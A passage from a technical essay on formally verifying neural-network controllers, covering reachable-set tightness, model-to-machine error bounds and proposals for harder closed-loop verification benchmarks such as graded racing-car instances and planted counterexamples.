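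These two experiments measure how tight the sets are. They do not prove a safety requirement or show that the tool can follow 72 variables for long. On a single quadrotor with a neural controller, extending the horizon fivefold increased the typical volume of the computed set from 1.9 to 18.6 times that of the sampled states. This counts only the runs in which the set stayed finite, and in 42 per cent of runs it did not. Splitting the three angles into eight pieces in total reduced the volume ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs without a finite set to 24 per cent.

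Shen and Chou used learned models for two smaller tasks. In the first, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The state has five variables, three for the block's position and angle and two for the pusher's position. It includes no speeds, so the contact is of the easier kind. The second task is planning a quadrotor's path. The learned model has only three variables, which give the drone's position, while the low-level controller uses the full equations in twelve variables.

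Shen and Chou trained the networks to keep the reachable sets small as well as to predict accurately. A planner then compares many sequences of commands and penalises those whose reachable sets come too close to an obstacle. The penalty discourages unsafe plans but does not forbid them. An ordinary planner without reachable sets put the pusher too close to the block, touched it by accident and could not recover. A real Kuka arm using reachable sets pushed the block to its target while replanning about ten times a second, though they give no success rate for the real arm.

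Long horizons and frequent contact remain difficult for the method, as Shen and Chou acknowledge.

### From the learned model to the machine

All these guarantees apply only to the model, and a learned model can differ greatly from the real machine where training data is scarce. Even with good equations, a mismatch between model and reality led the racing car to crash in front of shiny surfaces.

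A bound on the model's error would carry the proof over. Suppose the model's prediction for one step is never wrong by more than e, and that the closed loop multiplies existing differences by at most a factor a per step. After k steps, the machine is within

e · (1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹)

of the model, and the tool can widen its reachable sets by this amount. With an error of 1 millimetre per step and 50 steps, the allowance is 18 millimetres if the loop shrinks differences by 5 per cent per step, and 50 millimetres if it leaves them unchanged. If the loop enlarges them by 5 per cent per step, the allowance is 21 centimetres, which is too much for most obstacle courses.

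If the network imitates known equations, a verifier can find e by computing the largest difference between the two over the whole region. Finding e is harder for a real machine, because engineers can only measure the error at the states they test. Shen and Chou suggest conformal prediction, which would turn these measurements into an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. The proof would then be a statistical statement about runs like those in the test data. A retrained controller may steer the machine into states that the tests never reached, so engineers would have to measure the error again.

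In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose using the same three parts to make AI systems in general safe: a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs are about symbols and not the physical world, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. The proposal defines its guarantees relative to the world model, so the dispute is mainly about whether anyone can build a model accurate enough and still simple enough to verify. The experiments above suggest that this is a long way off. Wu and colleagues needed special training to verify 15 steps for one drone among five fixed obstacles, and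 Shen and Chou's 72-variable sets cover two seconds of flight.

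## What a demanding benchmark should contain

Each published test is hard in one or two respects and easy in the rest. For example, the tests with the largest plants have short horizons, and those with the longest horizons have small plants. A more demanding benchmark would combine several difficulties while still showing which of them caused a tool to fail.

### Nine cases side by side

The camera task in the table comes from Geng and colleagues' 2025 paper, the quadrotor among obstacles from Wu and colleagues, and the six linked quadrotors from Shen and Chou. LSNC-ReLU is the VNN-COMP benchmark on a Lyapunov function. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

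| Case | State variables | Observation | Network | Control steps | Dynamics | Specification | Disturbance | Real-world data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 4 | 21–41 laser distances | 2 × 64 or 2 × 128 | 70 | Nonlinear | Stay 0.3 m from the walls | None | 240 runs |
| Cart and pole with camera | 4 | 9,216 pixels | – | 20 | Nonlinear | Avoid unsafe states | None | None |
| ARCH cart and pole | 4 | State | – | 500 | Nonlinear | Within 0.001 from second 8 on | None | None |
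| ARCH unicycle | 4 | State | 1 × 500 | 50 | Nonlinear | Reach a small region | Very small | None |
| ARCH spacecraft docking | 4 | State | 2 × 256 | 40 | Linear | Speed limit that depends on distance | None | None |
| ARCH quadrotor | 12, six of them uncertain | State | 3 × 64 | 50 | Nonlinear | Stay in a range of altitudes | None | None |
| Quadrotor among obstacles | 12 | State | – | 15 | Neural network | Avoid five fixed obstacles | None | None |
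| Six linked quadrotors | 72 | State | – | 100 | Nonlinear | None | – | None |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | State | 275 parameters | 1 | Neural network | V falls in a ring-shaped region | None | None |

No case combines a laser or camera with more than four state variables. The case with 72 variables has no requirement to prove, and only the racing car case includes recordings from a real machine. Waite and colleagues came closest to a combined test by adding sensor faults, learned from real runs, to the racing car case. Their proof for a single turn took 2.8 years of computing time.

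### Raising one factor at a time

A benchmark should start from an instance that tools can solve and change one factor at a time. Otherwise, if a tool fails on a task with twelve state variables, a camera and 500 control steps, nobody can tell which of the three was too much. In the racing car study, which did this on a small scale, Verisig could handle either the larger network or the 41 rays, but not both.

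This result also shows why the hardest instances should combine the difficulties, since their joint effect can only be measured by testing them together. Uncertainty about the car's position along the track multiplied the computing time by about 175, and sensor faults multiplied the number of pieces by about 200. If the two effects multiplied, a proof that included both would take roughly 35,000 times as long. The true figure could be higher, because a wider set of positions makes more faults possible at once, or lower, because pieces small enough to handle the faults may already be small enough to handle the uncertainty about position.

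Designers can also measure difficulty instead of guessing it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an image benchmark built this way. Its designer ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 runs hit the limit. For each network he then drew two questions that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that the tool had not solved. The sample covers a wide range of difficulty for α,β-CROWN, but it underrepresents questions that are easy for this tool and hard for others. A fairer version would measure difficulty with several tools.

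### Specifications that relate variables and moments

Most ARCH specifications limit each variable separately. A tool can prove such a limit even if it doesn't track which values occur together. In the docking task, however, the speed limit depends on the distance to the target. Suppose that a spacecraft 150 metres from its target moves at 0.45 metres per second and slows steadily to 0.25 by the time it is 50 metres away. The limit is 0.51 metres per second at 150 metres and 0.30 at 50 metres, so the spacecraft obeys it throughout. A box around these states also contains a spacecraft 50 metres away at 0.45 metres per second, which breaks the limit. Only a tool that keeps the relation between speed and distance can finish the proof.

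Requirements with deadlines are harder in another way. For example, a rule might require a racing car to be back in the middle of the hallway within two seconds of entering a turn. Cars that start at different points enter the turn at different times, so the tool has to track how long each has been in the turn as an additional state variable. This rule is also closer to what engineers want than a fixed time limit, because a real car does not start its lap at a known distance from the first corner.

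### Disturbances and model error

A proof that assumes exact equations does not cover wind, friction or a worn tyre. Among the twelve ARCH tasks, only the unicycle has a continuous disturbance, an unknown error of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration. If the controller does not react, this error can change the speed over the ten seconds by at most 0.001, a tenth of the uncertainty in the starting speed.

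The task also leaves open whether the error may change during a run. JuliaReach's developers treat it as an unknown constant, according to Sasaki and colleagues. For some plants, this choice matters a great deal. Consider a weight on a spring that obeys

d²x/dt² = −x + w

where w is a push between −0.1 and 0.1. If the weight starts at rest at x = 0, a constant push moves it at most 0.2 from its starting point. But a push that always points in the direction of motion adds 0.2 to the swing every time the weight turns round. After ten half-swings, or about 31 seconds, the weight is 2.0 away. A proof for constant pushes would miss a tenfold larger movement.

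A benchmark should state how large a disturbance can be and how fast it can change. A constant disturbance adds one uncertain dimension, while one that can change at every control step adds a dimension for each step, or 50 for the unicycle. Splitting all of these dimensions is infeasible, so a task with such a disturbance favors tools that can bound its effect in some other way.

A benchmark should base the size of the disturbance on measurements. Ivanov and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the undisturbed laser readings were within 5 centimetres of their model. If each of 21 rays stayed within 5 centimetres 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 21 would do so in only 11 per cent of scans, and a proof for errors of up to 5 centimetres would not apply to the other 89 per cent. The errors are probably not independent, since a wrong estimate of the car's heading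 affects many rays at once, but a benchmark should still report the share of complete scans that its error bound covers.

### Long horizons, counted in control steps

Over-approximation can grow at every control step, so the ten-second cart and pole task, with its 500 steps, has a longer horizon in practice than the 40-second docking task. A benchmark can add steps by lengthening the run, which tests whether errors stay bounded over time. It can also add them by making the controller act more often within the same run, which tests how much error the tool adds each time it passes a set from the plant to the network and back. The ARCH suite does neither for a fixed plant, so its results don't show whether the cart and pole task is hard because of its number of steps, its narrow target or its controller.

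### Recordings of the real machine

Ivanov and colleagues published the data from all 240 of their real runs. Such recordings can show that the model behind a safety proof is wrong, though they cannot prove a controller safe. If the observation model does not allow a recorded scan at the car's position, the proof does not cover that moment of the run.

Whoever builds the model should not see all the recordings, because some are needed to test it. Waite and colleagues' fault model had no new runs left for testing. The organisers of a benchmark could publish half of the recordings and keep the other half to test submitted models. They should also split the data by hallway, because two runs past the same glass door are not independent evidence.

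### Safe and unsafe instances

A benchmark needs enough unsafe instances, because a tool that always answered "verified" would get full marks on a suite of safe controllers. VNN-COMP discourages guessing by giving 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one, so a guess gains points on average only if it is right more than 93.75 per cent of the time. This penalty deters tools from always answering "verified" when about half of the properties hold, but not when nearly all of them do. In LinearizeNN, the benchmark on aircraft taxiing, 59 of 60 properties hold, so a tool that always answered "verified" would get 590 points and lose 150, for a total of 440 out of 600.

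The unsafe instances should also be hard to recognise. At VNN-COMP 2026, a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple searched for counterexamples by following the network's slope, then computed bounds without splitting. In the main part of the competition, it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN. It completed only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many as the winner. Most of the known violations were therefore easy to find. The violation in the ARCH airplane benchmark is also easy to find, because a run from one corner of the starting set fails.

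SuperSimple's developer entered it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. A closed-loop competition could use a similar baseline that simulates a few hundred runs from corners and random points, then tries once to prove the property without splitting.

### Planted counterexamples

A tool's answer is hard to check when no other tool can solve the same instance. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from VNN-COMP 2023 in which the tool Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark with image transformers. No participant found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

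Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to have counterexamples chosen in advance. For each planted instance, they picked an input near the edge of the permitted range and trained the network to misclassify it, while also training the network to classify correctly the inputs that a search for counterexamples would try. These two aims conflict because fixing one input often breaks another. To address this, the researchers kept the results of the last 300 rounds of searching in the training data, and trained the network to score the wrong answer only slightly above the correct one at the planted input.

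They discarded a planted counterexample if a much stronger search could find it, which left 206 in 26 networks. In the two networks where they measured it, the average distance from a planted input to the nearest correctly classified one was less than 0.001, while the permitted range extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. They also mixed in ordinary instances so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

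The benchmark exposed errors in three well-known tools. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT declared all nine instances verified when splitting on neurons. The error came from a software library that both tools use, which treated the windows in a certain kind of averaging layer as non-overlapping, although in this network they overlapped. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the error, because both gave the same wrong answer. The library's developers have since fixed it. Marabou's 2023 version also wrongly verified most of the planted instances on transformers and all of them on one other network, for reasons that are still unknown.

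Soundness tests have become more important because writing a verifier now takes much less effort. Two people had the AI programming assistant Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and the tool came second at VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for Vibecheck, while eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. But the organisers can count a false proof as wrong only if they know of a counterexample, so a tool with no listed errors may still be unsound.

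SoundnessBench covers networks in isolation. For a closed loop, an organiser could plant a fault with a few additional neurons. Three ReLU neurons produce a narrow peak in a variable z:

peak(z) = (h/w) · [ReLU(z − a + w) − 2 ReLU(z − a) + ReLU(z − a − w)]

This equals h at z = a and zero wherever z is more than w away from a. If another ReLU neuron receives the sum of the peaks for four state variables, minus 3h, it changes the command only when all four variables are close to chosen values. If each peak covers a hundredth of its variable's starting range, fewer than one random start in 100 million triggers the fault on the first step.

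One wrong command may not cause a crash, because the controller can correct it in the next step. The organiser would therefore have to confirm the violation by computing guaranteed bounds on that one run. A developer could also program a tool to look for the pattern of neurons that creates the planted fault, whereas SoundnessBench spreads its faults over the whole network through training. SAT ReLU, another VNN-COMP benchmark, has known verdicts without planted faults. Its designer translates logic puzzles with known answers into networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without.

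### Checking a claimed violation

Rounding errors can make a counterexample invalid. Suppose a network's output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.99995. A sound tool can prove this property, but if the organisers accept violations within a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool can submit an input with the output 0.99995 as a counterexample and also count as correct.

VNN-COMP 2026 closed this gap. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the permitted range, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. For a closed loop, rounding errors can grow over hundreds of steps, so organisers would need to compute bounds that enclose the entire run, as CORA and JuliaReach already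 do when they falsify a controller. Ladner and colleagues name a more ambitious long-term goal of requiring every proof to be in a form that a separate program can check.

### Credit for a partial proof

ARCH lists an instance as verified, falsified or unknown, so a tool that proves most of a starting set safe gets the same entry as one that proves nothing. On the cart-pole benchmark, CORA's developers reported a proof for a smaller starting set they chose themselves. If another tool's developers chose a different smaller set, the two results would be hard to compare.

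Organisers could solve this by dividing the starting set into a fixed grid and counting the cells that each tool verifies or falsifies. With ten cells in each of the cart's four dimensions, CORA's proof would cover 256 of 10,000 cells. The proof for the racing car with 41 rays would score 98 out of 100 if each of its pieces counted as one cell.

Shares of this kind are easy to misread in high dimensions. A proof that covers 90 per cent of the range of each of twelve variables covers only 28 per cent of the cells. A share of 99 per cent can also mislead if the missing cells are the ones closest to a wall. The organisers should therefore publish a map of the unsettled cells with the score, and list complete proofs separately.

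### Equal machines and fixed settings

VNN-COMP lets each team choose among three rented computers of about equal cost. One has 64 processors and no graphics card, while the other two have fewer processors and a graphics card. This is fairer than using a single machine, because some tools depend on a graphics card and others cannot use one. ARCH runs all tools on the same server, which makes running times easier to compare but may favour tools suited to it.

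VNN-COMP also limits each benchmark to six hours in total, but closed-loop proofs would need more. The racing car's proof with 41 rays took about 331 core-hours, or more than five hours on a 64-core machine, so this one instance would use almost all of that time.

A verification tool's settings matter as much as the hardware it runs on. JuliaReach's developers set its absolute tolerance, which controls how accurately the tool follows the plant, to 0.000000001 for the pendulums and 0.5 for spacecraft docking. The published running times do not include the trial and error needed to find these values.

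Kaulen and colleagues report that at VNN-COMP 2025, by contrast, participants had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets. Developers could still adapt a tool to a family of problems, but not to individual instances. A closed-loop competition could do the same by publishing its instance generator and keeping secret the random numbers that select the final instances until participants have fixed their settings.

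### Generated variants

Generating instances also keeps a benchmark useful for longer. The 2026 version of VNN-COMP's Relusplitter entry has 120 instances based on four older benchmarks, and includes both the original networks and versions rewritten to be harder to analyse. Each rewritten network computes the same function as its original, so any difference in a tool's results between the two comes from how the network is written.

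An organiser can vary a control problem in less artificial ways, such as changing the width of a hallway, moving an obstacle or shifting the starting set. Each change creates a new instance with a new answer, and a tool's stored settings may no longer work for it.

A benchmark can test soundness by changing a problem in ways that must leave the answer the same. For example, if we mirror the hallway, the laser scan and the steering command, a safe controller for a right turn becomes a safe controller for a left turn. A tool that verifies one and falsifies the other has made an error, even if nobody knows the correct answer. If it verifies one and answers "unknown" for the other, its result depends on details that should not matter, though this is not an error.

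### A file format for the whole loop

A benchmark should also come in a form that tools can read, so that developers don't have to retype the problem. ARCH distributes its plants as MATLAB functions, most of its networks in the standard ONNX format, and its specifications as plain text, which makes mistakes more likely. The 2026 description of the collision avoidance task gives climb rates of 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound and presumably means feet per minute. According to the same description, the time until the aircraft meet falls by one each second, but the equation adds one. Developers who know the task will correct both errors without noticing, but a newcomer might build the wrong system.

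Sasaki and colleagues would like a standard similar to VNN-LIB, the language used for VNN-COMP problems. They also suggest a single file for the connection between plant and controller, the control period and the specification. To define an instance completely, the file would also need the observation model, the starting set, the horizon and the disturbances, with units for every quantity. It would have to specify whether the controller holds its command between readings, because immrax and the other ARCH tools got different answers for the pendulum when they differed on this point.

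The original VNN-LIB could not express a closed loop, because a question could not use the same network more than once. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) allows several networks and repeated uses of each, and it defines precisely what every question means. In principle, a loop with 50 control steps could become one question that applies the controller 50 times, with the plant's equations linking each step to the next. This would suit plants that move in discrete steps, but for continuous motion the question would also have to cover the states between readings.

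Developers have adopted the new version quickly. At VNN-COMP 2026, every benchmark in the main part of the competition came in both versions, and tools could handle most of the new files. Four more benchmarks came only in the new version. One of them has 50 instances on nonlinear adaptive cruise control, but Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of it. The lack of standardised benchmarks for multi-step verification, which Marzari and colleagues complain about, is therefore partly a problem of file formats, which is easier to fix than the difficulty of verification.

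### An illustration: a family of racing cars

The following hypothetical benchmark illustrates how the requirements fit together. It starts with the racing car that Verisig verified in 2020 and allows each tool 24 hours on a 64-core machine (1,536 core-hours) per instance.

| Factor | Starting level | Increases | What they test | What would count as progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser rays | 21 | 41, 121, 361, 1,081 | The observation model and its branching | A complete proof with 121 rays or more |
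| Track | One 90-degree right turn | A 120-degree turn; a left turn followed by a right turn; hallway widths drawn at random | More walls in view and unfamiliar shapes | Proofs on new shapes without new settings |
| Sensor faults | None | Small errors on every ray; a shiny patch at a known place; a shiny patch anywhere on one wall | Scans that the car's state does not determine | A proof for every position of the patch |
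| Network | 2 × 64 | 2 × 128; 2 × 256; a convolutional network | Bounds on the controller | A proof for the convolutional network |
| Starting set | 20 cm across the hallway | Also 24 cm along it; also 2 degrees of heading | Splitting in several dimensions | A proof with far fewer pieces than a uniform grid needs |

The numbers of rays are chosen so that each smaller scan is part of the next larger one. Taking every third, ninth, 27th or 54th ray of a full 1,081-ray scan gives 361, 121, 41 or 21 rays. To keep the cars' behaviour similar, the organisers could train all the networks to imitate the same steering commands. They could not completely separate the effect of the number of rays from the effect of network size, because more rays also make the network larger. A first layer of 64 neurons has 1,344 weights for 21 rays and 69,184 for 1,081.

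Faults need a physical description for the same reason. Five missing rays are almost a quarter of a 21-ray scan but less than half a per cent of a full 1,081-ray scan. A shiny patch 20 centimetres wide, seen head-on from a metre away, covers about 11 degrees at any resolution, so it affects at most one ray in the smaller scan and about 46 in the full one.

Testing every combination of levels would take 960 configurations. Changing one factor at a time takes only 16, including the one with every factor at its starting level. Another four could raise all the factors together, ending with a full scan, random hallways, a patch anywhere, a convolutional network and uncertainty in three dimensions of the starting state. Each of the 20 configurations would have three controllers, one trained ordinarily, one trained for verifiability and one with a planted fault, making 60 instances in total.

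The earlier proofs suggest where today's limits might be. On the machines of the time, the easiest 21-ray controller took 53 core-hours to verify, the larger networks took 151 or more, and the 41-ray controller took 331, all within the allowance. A 90-degree turn with 24 centimetres of uncertainty along the track took about 5,800 core-hours, almost four times the allowance, and Waite and colleagues' proof with learned faults took about 25,000. Those two studies used somewhat different controllers and requirements, and computers and tools have improved since. But the figures suggest that current tools would handle the first increase in rays and network size and fail at the first serious increase in faults or starting uncertainty, which leaves room to measure progress.

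Each controller should also have to complete the turn within a time limit. Otherwise, developers could make proofs easier by training a controller that drives badly. In Wu and colleagues' lane-following task, for example, the verified controller earned little more than half the reward of the best alternative.

### Objections to harder benchmarks

A benchmark that no tool can solve cannot show which tool is better. Starting the series with instances that tools can already solve avoids this problem, and partial credit separates tools even on instances that none of them finishes. Tools might still score zero for years on the combined instances at the top of the series, which would be useful mainly as a warning against overstating what the tools can do.

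Changing the tasks every year would also make it impossible to track progress, which is one reason the ARCH suite has stayed the same. Ladner and colleagues suggest scored benchmarks specifically for comparing results across years. A fixed core of old instances can be used for this, and newly generated instances can test whether the progress carries over. If a tool becomes ten times as fast on the core but no faster on new instances, its developers have probably tuned it to the core instances.

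A harder suite should still include small systems, because they isolate causes and expose bugs that large systems hide. Zhou and colleagues kept their networks small, with 10 to 75 inputs, because a tool that runs out of time on a large network gives no answer to check. Soundness tests should therefore stay small even if the rest of the suite grows.

Difficulty and realism are separate properties of a benchmark. SAT ReLU and Relusplitter can be hard without resembling any machine, while the building with 100 heated rooms is fairly realistic but easy to verify because it is monotone. Recorded runs help to check whether a model is realistic, and changing one factor at a time shows what makes it hard. Neither method helps to decide which realistic tasks matter most. Engineers in industry could help to choose them, but many of their models are secret or exist only as simulators that do not allow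 a proof.

These requirements answer the objection about tuning least well. Secret random numbers prevent developers from tuning to individual instances, but developers can still tune to the family, because they have to know it in advance to support its plants and sensors. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) gave 8 May as the tentative deadline for new benchmarks and 30 June for the final tool scripts, which left more than seven weeks for tuning. NNV's developers openly adapt their method to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. Organisers could allow only one set of settings for the whole suite, or add a family that nobody has seen, but many tools would then fail because they lack a feature, not because their method is weak.

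Harder benchmarks also take more computing time. If every run used its full time limit, the 60 racing car instances would take about 92,000 core-hours per tool. The time limits at VNN-COMP 2026 add up to 147.5 hours per tool, or about 9,400 core-hours on a 64-core machine, and its organisers already describe the cost of rented computers as high. They have published their evaluation software so that teams can test their tools on their own servers first. For the racing cars, the organisers could save most of the computing time by running a harder instance only if the tool has made some progress on the one before it. This would occasionally miss a tool that fails on an easy instance but succeeds on a harder one, as happened in the racing car study with networks of different sizes.
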